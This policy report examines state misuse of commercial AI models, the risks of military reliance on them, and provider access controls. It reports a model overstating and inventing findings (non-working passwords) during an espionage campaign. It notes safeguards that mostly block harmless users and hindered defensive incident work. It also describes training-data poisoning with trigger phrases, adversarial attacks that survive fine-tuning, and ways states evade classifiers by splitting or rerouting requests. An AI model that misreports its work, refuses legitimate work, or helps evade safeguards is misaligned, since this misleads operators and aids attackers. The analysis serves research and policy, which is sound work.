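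Withholding Anthropic's Mythos Preview from the public made a difference. When the model was announced in April 2026, no open model could build sophisticated attacks by itself from start to finish. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They judge that GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to everyone about five months later, though Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 somewhat below Mythos Preview, at 160 to 165. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as the defenders.

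A developer could therefore wait to publish its model's weights until a free model is equally capable. It would have to compare the most dangerous skills separately, since a model with a lower overall score may still be the best at one of them. It would also have to consider what other developers could learn from the weights, because even a model no better than the free ones could help a Chinese laboratory build its next model.

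If part of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, better safeguards against copying would widen the gap. Withholding a frontier model would then keep its capabilities from rivals for longer.

The gap of a few months between open and closed models is also a poor measure of danger. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. If an open model can break into a bank's network, the bank is at risk even if a closed model could have done it sooner. That risk is a good reason not to be the first to publish a dangerous capability, but a weaker reason to withhold one that is already publicly available.

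China's army may need foreign open weights least, because Chinese developers can supply it with unpublished models. States that can't train a strong model themselves have more to gain, and they can currently get the best free ones from China. That supply may not last. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing stopped new releases, the existing weights would still circulate, but an American company that published a better model would give those states a capability they could not download elsewhere.

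## What have rival states done with these models?

People linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have used American AI models to break into networks, write propaganda and collect information on military targets. Some have used them to write software for weapons. Anthropic has disclosed six such cases but has not reported that any of the weapons entered service. China's army appears to be buying Chinese models.

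### How good is the evidence?

AI companies provide the strongest evidence because they can often see what a suspicious customer asked and what the model answered. Procurement records are weaker evidence, research papers are weaker still, and officials' statements are the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use observed by the provider | What the customer asked for and received | What the customer did with it afterwards |
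| Procurement records | What an army wants and whom it pays | Whether the product arrived, worked or reached troops |
| Research papers | What the authors built and tested | Whether any unit adopted it |
| Officials' claims without published evidence | What the official asserts | Whether it is true |

Even the providers see only part of the misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic can detect misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may avoid monitoring by using open models or other providers. Anthropic also describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such misuse is, and they may leave out the most skilled hackers.

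### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

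Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The estimate measures the share of work, so a person could do a tenth of it and still make every important decision.

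Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could verify little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state. It also published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders in their networks. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work rests on its own analysis of the volume and timing of requests. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so the novelty was how much of the work the model coordinated.

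In February 2026, CyberScoop reported that Google had seen no state group use its Gemini models to automate large parts of an attack, and suggested that hackers might still be struggling to do this. Google cannot see what people do with Claude, so its finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign, though it makes that campaign look unusual.

### Espionage in 2026

Google's reports describe a rapid change over the following months. In February, Google called language models essential tools for government-backed hackers, who used them for technical research, targeting and writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. But Google had not yet seen these groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities", according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

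In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use. On 16 November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly going beyond simple prompts and deploying groups of AI agents. The November edition covers Gemini and other developers' tools, including non-American models.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who added that the threat actors' operations had benefited. His assumption is well informed, but it is weaker evidence than an observed case.

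The North Korean cases are fairly modest. CyberScoop reported that one group consulted Gemini "multiple days a week" for technical support and for new malware code when the group got stuck. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran*, North Korean hackers also used Gemini to profile people at security and defence companies before phishing them.

A Russian group obtained material of much clearer military value. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with Russian state espionage and with public reports that link it to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used Claude throughout its operations, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over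 several days of analysis, it identified the system's components and suppliers and learned details of an unannounced product.

Such information could help an army jam, copy or evade a drone. Anthropic did not see whether Russia's forces used it. Human operators chose each target, and the group already had skilled hackers.

A group in China, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and ran a research programme that looked for unknown software flaws around the clock. One part of the programme produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. Anthropic calls this espionage, and the group's collection of foreign military documents matched the priorities of China's intelligence services. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and the group focused its hands-on break-ins on Chinese victims. It's hard to tell whether the group's members were working for the state,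 hoping to sell to it or training for jobs in the security industry.

An Iran-linked user had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region, using public sources such as transponder data and the captions on military photographs. Claude could save an analyst a lot of time on this work, but a list of ships' past positions is not enough to hit a moving ship, and nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that an Iranian unit used the handbooks. American forces also reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran.

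### Weapons projects

Anthropic's six weapons-related cases come from China, Russia and Yemen. Four involved designing weapons or the software that controls them, and two involved buying parts or gathering intelligence.

| Origin | Work done with Claude | Furthest result Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing that appears to have failed |
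| China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Targeting software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, including a simulation with 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying dual-use goods through other countries | Requests to suppliers and changes to an order described as already shipped |
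| China | Intelligence on foreign microwave weapons | Briefings written for senior officials |

The Taiwan case has the closest known link to the Chinese army. Anthropic connected the user to several Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability, and its list of Taiwanese targets included major air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic could tell what the software was meant to do, but not whether its estimates were accurate or whether any commander wanted it.

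The drone developers seem to have been freelancers. They claimed to have received money from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work. The developers designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. A working simulation is far from a swarm that can survive jamming and bad weather, but they had begun testing on real hardware.

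The cell in northern Yemen came closest to using a weapon. It was working on a guided rocket and on designs for ballistic missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Within hours of the apparently failed test, its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests.

### Propaganda and surveillance

Propaganda is easier to measure than espionage because its results are public. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to a single platform or community, to Category Six.

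OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put the activity in Category One because most posts attracted little or no attention. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in exposing foreign critics of them, but it did not claim that the campaign had changed anyone's mind.

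A Russian campaign to promote a supposed expert institute in Israel also reached fairly small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI rated another Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. An Iranian operation exposed at the same time placed almost 100 articles under false names.

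ChatGPT may have contributed little to the Russian operation's reach. The operators mostly used the model to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to forge leaked documents, but much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A model makes text easier to produce, but operators still need an audience. A Russian operation that Anthropic found in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it could broadcast through a local radio station.

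Police and security agencies have used Claude for surveillance. Anthropic linked one set of accounts to Chinese municipal police and state security bodies. The users produced daily briefings on dissidents and asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Two Iranian units built tools to identify and profile social media users. These cases are good evidence that states have used Claude, but they have little to do with warfare.

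### What the Chinese army builds and buys

In 2024, Chinese researchers reported building a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. It became a well-known example of an American open-weight model adapted for military use. But a tool described in a research paper is still far from military deployment. Chinese open models have also become stronger since then, so a Chinese military researcher starting the same project now would have little reason to choose Llama.

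Requests for proposals, in which the army invites companies to bid for work, are a better guide to what it wants now. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of them from 2023 and 2024, covering command, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Rescana's *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List* puts the sample at more than 9,000. The sample ends just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it doesn't capture the demand that followed.

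An earlier study from the same Georgetown University centre, CSET, used notices of contracts the army had awarded. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that the sample covered 2,857 AI-related notices from the same two years, with 1,560 winning organisations. Only 338 of these won more than once, and nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners reported no state ownership. An American AI company that sells to a private Chinese firm may therefore be unable to tell that the firm also works for the army.

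Two later studies deal with language models specifically. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems* drew on the Chinese army's procurement platform, where some defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools. The study covered hundreds of tenders that involved DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts to build the model into military systems. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders, and China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

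*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2026) concluded that the Chinese army is adopting commercial language models. Drawing on CSET's continuing analysis of army procurement, it described requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other leading Chinese laboratories.

A request shows only that an office wanted something, and an award shows only that a company won the work. The public documents also leave out secret purchases, which may include the most important systems. Still, the large number of tenders over several years strongly suggests that the army wants these models. The developers that the Observatory names are all Chinese.

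Dees, the retired general, goes further than the tenders, writing that China and its partners are moving aggressively to deploy AI using open models such as DeepSeek, which can be adapted for military and intelligence work. The tenders support his claim of Chinese interest, but he names no unit, system or operation.

### What difference did American models make?

Anthropic measures "uplift" by comparing the harm an attacker does with AI to the harm that attacker would do without it. A government deciding whether to restrict American models needs instead to compare what the attacker did with Claude to what it could have done with the best alternative.

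Suppose a team would need ten weeks to write a program without AI, four weeks with a free Chinese model and three weeks with Claude. Using Claude saves the team seven weeks, but the free model would have saved six of them.

Anthropic makes no such comparison in its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, but it does say the case probably reflects how attackers use frontier models in general. This implies that another strong model might have worked as well. OpenAI found it ironic that the Chinese operators used American AI to criticise American AI, but said it could not determine why they had chosen American AI.

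AISI estimates that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones for most of 2025. If the spies in the September 2025 case had been limited to open models, they would have had one roughly as capable as the best closed models from between November 2024 and March 2025. That may have been too weak for such an autonomous campaign.

By the summer of 2026 the difference was smaller. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. AISI found that an open Chinese model released that June roughly matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. An attacker who lost access to Claude might have managed many of the same tasks with the open model, though perhaps not the longest attacks.

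The models also seem to have helped mainly by saving labour, which another capable model could do. In October 2025, IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to create novel offensive capabilities. Almost a year later, Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. Saving labour can still matter a great deal, because it can let a small team attack more targets or repair its tools faster than defenders can block them.

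Many of the attackers hid their location to use American models when they could have downloaded Chinese ones for free, so they presumably thought the American models were better or easier to use. But they also had substitutes. The developer of the Taiwan targeting software ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. A platform used by virologists at civilian and military institutions abroad sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic did not name the countries or say whether those other models were American.

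OpenAI has seen similar mixing, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run on local computers. A refusal from ChatGPT is unlikely to stop an agency that has such models.

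American technology may have helped the Chinese army more indirectly. The Observatory notes that many of the models in the tenders, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek and Alibaba distilled Claude, an army office that buys their models may also get some abilities that came from an American model.

The cell in Yemen probably had more to gain from direct access than the Chinese army did. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once to write code, do research and check the results. A free Chinese model might have done some of this work, but Anthropic did not test one on the same tasks. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

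## What does an army risk by using a model its enemy can study?

If an army builds on a commercial model, its enemies can practise against a system much like the army's own. They can look for the model's mistakes, work out which inputs cause them, and perhaps tamper with the data it learns from. The army also depends on a supplier that can change the product or stop providing it.

### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

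Khlaaf and colleagues made the best-known case against military use of commercial models in 2024. Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies train commercial models on data from the web and from data brokers, including personal data about civilians.
2. Personal data are useful for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.
3. No known method reliably removes personal data from a trained model or stops people with ordinary API access from extracting them.
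4. Commercial models are widely available, so rivals can use them for the same military purposes.
5. An army that builds on a commercial model inherits its weaknesses, and cannot trace where all the data came from or who worked on them.

They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI systems and personal data from commercial models. Developers would keep personal data out of training sets, and military suppliers would document every step of development. Governments would examine whether armies could have foundation models not built on commercial ones. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar view, that armed forces must develop their own language models if they really want to embrace the technology.

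The premises about personal data are the weakest part of the argument. The main example is a group of Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, that used personal data to help select targets in Gaza, but Khlaaf and colleagues accept that none of the three is a foundation model. According to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024), the Israeli publication +972 put Lavender's error rate at nearly 10%. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine cannot build anything like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. This suggests that targeting depends mostly on the data an army collects and feeds into the system, since the old web pages a chatbot was trained on won't show where someone is today.

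The argument about inherited weaknesses would apply even to a model trained without personal data, such as one trained only on chemistry textbooks and computer code.

Khlaaf and colleagues also criticise the policy debate for centring on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They call these dangers hypothetical and argue that the focus led governments to the wrong remedies, such as computing thresholds and limits on publishing model weights. Neither addresses surveillance and targeting, which armies were already using AI for.

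Later evidence supports much of this criticism, because the weapons-related cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 mostly concerned conventional weapons. But rare cases can still deserve attention if the harm would be great enough.

### Learning a model's habits

Anyone with a subscription can give a model the same problem hundreds of times and record its answers. If an army's staff takes advice from that model, an enemy may be able to use those answers to predict the advice.

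In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on Payne's escalation scale.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it had a deadline. In the four games without one, its median peak escalation level was 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four. In the eight games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike, and it won six. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

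A foreign intelligence service could run the same experiment, since Payne used commercial models. Some of what it learned might stay useful after an upgrade, because Payne saw striking parallels with the behaviour of an earlier generation of models. But the games also show how such knowledge can mislead. In two games with deadlines, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint, expected it to hold back again, and lost to a nuclear strike. (In both games, a random accident built into the simulation made the strike heavier than GPT-5.2 had chosen.)

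Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. A real headquarters would also give the model different instructions and have officers review its advice. The experiment is good evidence that models have tendencies an outsider can measure, but much weaker evidence that an enemy could use those tendencies to predict an army's decisions.

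### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

An army may hope that fine-tuning makes its private version of a model different enough to be safe. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this hope on speech recognition. They fine-tuned four publicly available models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, as an organisation might do for its own use. Then, without querying the fine-tuned versions, they made nearly imperceptible changes to recordings, choosing the changes that most confused the original public models.

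The fine-tuned versions also mistranscribed the altered recordings. Their average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken, rose from 16.4 to 92.6, high enough to make a transcript useless. The weakness persisted even when the researchers fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

The attack requires the original model's weights, so the result applies most directly to armies that build on open-weight models. With a closed model such as Claude, an enemy can query the public version but cannot inspect its weights. The experiment covered speech models and models derived directly from them, which doesn't establish Khlaaf and colleagues' broader claim that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models.

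### Tampering with training data

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Someone could plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger phrase. The model would behave normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests may miss the problem.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data. A hundred were not enough. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents still worked, so the attacker did not need to control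 a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, as researchers used to assume.

For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens. A 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. If the finding holds for larger models, adding clean data gives a developer little protection.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of tampered examples mattered far more than their share of the data. This is a problem for the proposal to insulate military systems, because an army that trained its own model would still need data, and some of the people who prepared it might work for the enemy. Insulation would help only if the army also controlled who supplied and handled its data.

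But the experiment is far from an attack on a working military system. Frontier models have many more than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is simple to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Do tuning and isolation protect a military version?

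Isolating a military model doesn't stop an attack that someone has prepared on a related public model. The altered recordings in *TransferBreaker* would work on an isolated system if it transcribed them. Defenders of commercial models can reply that armies use tuned versions on closed networks, where an enemy cannot send queries or read the answers. That isolation does protect the army's secrets.

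There is better evidence for tuning that targets the weakness. Nafez and colleagues developed a method that trains the private version on attacks designed for the public one. It cut the error rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8, while errors on normal recordings rose only from 16.4 to 18.9. An attacker who knew the method and used it to train a substitute model raised the error rate to between 37 and 49 in six tests, still well below the 92.6 without the defence.

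Such work takes time, but in its AI strategy of 9 January the Pentagon ordered that the latest models reach its users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). It made this a primary criterion for buying models and declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Replacing models quickly gives an enemy less time to study each one, but it also leaves the army little time to study a model before using it.

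### Does public use find faults sooner?

A commercial model has millions of users and many independent researchers looking for its faults, while a secret military model has only its own testers. In July 2025, for example, Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the public noticed quickly. A similar change to a model used by only a few analysts might have gone unnoticed for longer.

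This reply is plausible, but none of the experiments described here compared how quickly people find faults in public and secret models. Repairing a fault also takes time, and while the army waits for a new version of a military copy such as Claude Gov, an enemy can read about the fault in a published paper.

Public testing may also miss the faults that matter most to an army. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI testing to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Similarly, a good score on general puzzles is poor evidence that a model can safely help to select targets, and civilians have no reason to test it for that.

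### Would a purpose-built model be worse?

A purpose-built model would cost an army more, but it is less clear whether it would also be weaker. The closest evidence, from small public models that researchers have fine-tuned on military material, is mixed.

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on American military doctrine and defence news. It answered 86.0% of their multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 72.0% before training, while GPT-5 scored 92.2%. GPT-5 helped select the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

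The American company EdgeRunner AI reported better results for its own product, a fine-tuned version of a small open-weight OpenAI model that runs without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares it with GPT-5 at three settings on each of four military tests, which the company wrote and keeps secret. The small model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The ties are weak evidence that the models are equal, because some of the tests were short. On the 142-question cyber test, the small model's error rate at the medium setting was 39% higher than GPT-5's, and this still counted as a tie.

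Small models may also be more dangerous in use. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on historical battles. Small models designed for portable devices broke the laws of war at rates of nearly 70%, while the leading closed models largely complied. These models were not built for military use, so training on military law might have improved them.

Neither of the fine-tuned models is insulated in the way Khlaaf and colleagues propose. EdgeRunner built its product from weights that OpenAI published. The *SALUTE* team, which includes staff of the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An enemy can download both originals and study them the way Nafez and colleagues studied the speech models.

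Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that a purely military model, like commercial ones, would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract data from it. Insulating it from commercial models would mainly deny the enemy a public copy to practise on. Nobody has yet shown that this benefit is worth the cost.

### Depending on a supplier

Even a model without technical faults can fail an army if the supplier changes it. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf cited the Grok episode and argued that a company's power to nudge a model towards a particular view gives it "far too much control over our military systems". This applies most to models that the supplier runs itself. Anthropic, by contrast, could not alter Claude Gov after delivery.

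A supplier's safeguards can also hinder urgent work. An article in War on the Rocks describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in. Its staff wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the safeguards on commercial frontier models obstructed this work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the job in hours rather than the usual days. The article's author has a commercial interest in the subject as a senior executive at Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands.

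Governments can interrupt the service too. The Pentagon ordered its offices to stop using Claude, and in June 2026 an American export order led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models. A foreign army that relies on an American model therefore depends on the U.S. government as well as on the company that provides the model.

The Pentagon has responded by using several suppliers. Its January strategy also requires modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. These measures are a sensible protection against losing one supplier, but they protect less against mistakes the models share.

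*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An army that buys only the best models may therefore get less variety than it would expect from the number of suppliers it uses.

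*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If an enemy finds a question that fools an army's model, the same question may also fool its backup.

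An army that downloads an open-weight model depends much less on suppliers, but its enemies can search the same weights for weaknesses. A private copy of a closed model, such as Claude Gov, avoids both problems until the army needs a new version. The Pentagon had the money and bargaining power to get such a copy, but a smaller army may have to choose between a closed model its supplier can switch off and an open-weight model its enemies can study.

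## How can a company control who uses its models?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, forbid certain uses, block particular requests, monitor accounts and close them. These controls stop many careless or opportunistic users. They work less well against a state, which can afford front companies and accounts with several suppliers. Most stop working once a customer runs its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

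### Registration and identity checks

A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is, and ideally who owns it, before the company supplies a service. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic asks for a physical identity document and a live selfie before unlocking certain features. A contractor, Persona, carries out the check. Anthropic can ban accounts that fail the check or try to connect from countries it does not serve.

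Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations that want fewer restrictions on security work to give their legal name, address and business registration number. Those details identify a company but not necessarily the people who control it.

Identity checks make it difficult to open accounts in bulk. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have been much harder to create if each had required a different passport and a matching face.

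Honest users have to hand over sensitive documents, and they suffer when the provider makes mistakes. OpenAI apologised for an error that forced some approved security users to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. It also required individual users in the programme to buy a physical security key by September 2026.

A state can get past identity checks more easily than ordinary criminals can, because it issues passports. It can also recruit citizens of a permitted country or register a company there.

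### Usage policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Even customers that Anthropic has vetted for security work may not use Claude for extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. OpenAI forbids its vetted users from reselling their access or from testing systems without the owner's permission.

Such rules, like the licences of open-weight models, mainly restrain companies that worry about lawsuits or losing a supplier. They also give the provider a reason to close an account. But they can hinder legitimate business. Anthropic requires a security firm it has approved to get separate approval for each service it offers to clients, and does not yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model themselves.

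A hostile intelligence service can simply break the rules and hope that nobody notices.

### Automatic refusals

Providers also block requests automatically. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or signs of distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

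The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Attackers are rare, so nearly all the people affected are harmless. Suppose that one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker and that the classifiers intervene in 4% of sessions. They would intervene in 400 of the 10,000 sessions, and at least 399 of those would belong to harmless users. The classifiers also affect some users more than others. Most office workers would never notice them, but Anthropic initially sent most biology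 and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Other customers don't face these extra refusals, but the method only works on users OpenAI already suspects.

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. A state can spend more time and money on a jailbreak than a criminal can. It can also divide a project into steps that look harmless, or give the suspicious steps to another model, as the platform used by virologists did.

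### Monitoring accounts

A series of requests can reveal an attack even if each one looks harmless. To find such patterns, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at these records, deletes them after the 30 days in almost all cases, and does not train models on them.

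Data retention reduces confidentiality for honest users. If a bank asks Mythos to look for flaws in its payment system, Anthropic may hold a list of the unrepaired flaws for a month. Some customers are exempt from data retention. Anthropic is also developing a system to monitor records stored on the customer's own infrastructure, but it was not yet available in early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

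Cloud resellers make monitoring harder. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of the automatic warnings, so Anthropic offers its security programme there only to organisations with the data exemption. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models when a customer comes through another platform, because it may know less about who is using the model and why.

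A state can exploit these gaps, as distillers do, by spreading its work over several suppliers.

### Suspension

A company can end a customer's access immediately by closing its account. Anthropic reserves the right to reduce or withdraw a vetted customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Customers can also lose access without misusing the models. One of Anthropic's security tiers allows up to 75 users, and if an organisation adds a 76th on the API, all its users lose the special access until it removes someone.

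A state whose account is suspended can open another. Suspension sets the state back further if the provider also checks identities, because the state then loses a front company or a recruit that took time to prepare.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Under trusted access, a company gives its strongest or least restricted model only to customers it has vetted. This differs from the controls described so far, in which everyone gets the same model and the company tries to catch misuse.

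Anthropic chose the first customers for Claude Mythos Preview itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the partners to repair such flaws before other people had a model that could find them.

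On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. They included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

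Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had said that safeguards must be both strong and precise, but it seems to have settled for strong ones that also blocked a lot of harmless work.

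Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on the same day, are the same underlying model. The public got Fable with all its safeguards, while the Glasswing partners got Mythos with the cyber safeguards lifted. Those safeguards matter because Mythos took only 31 minutes in testing to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An American export order interrupted access to both models later that month.

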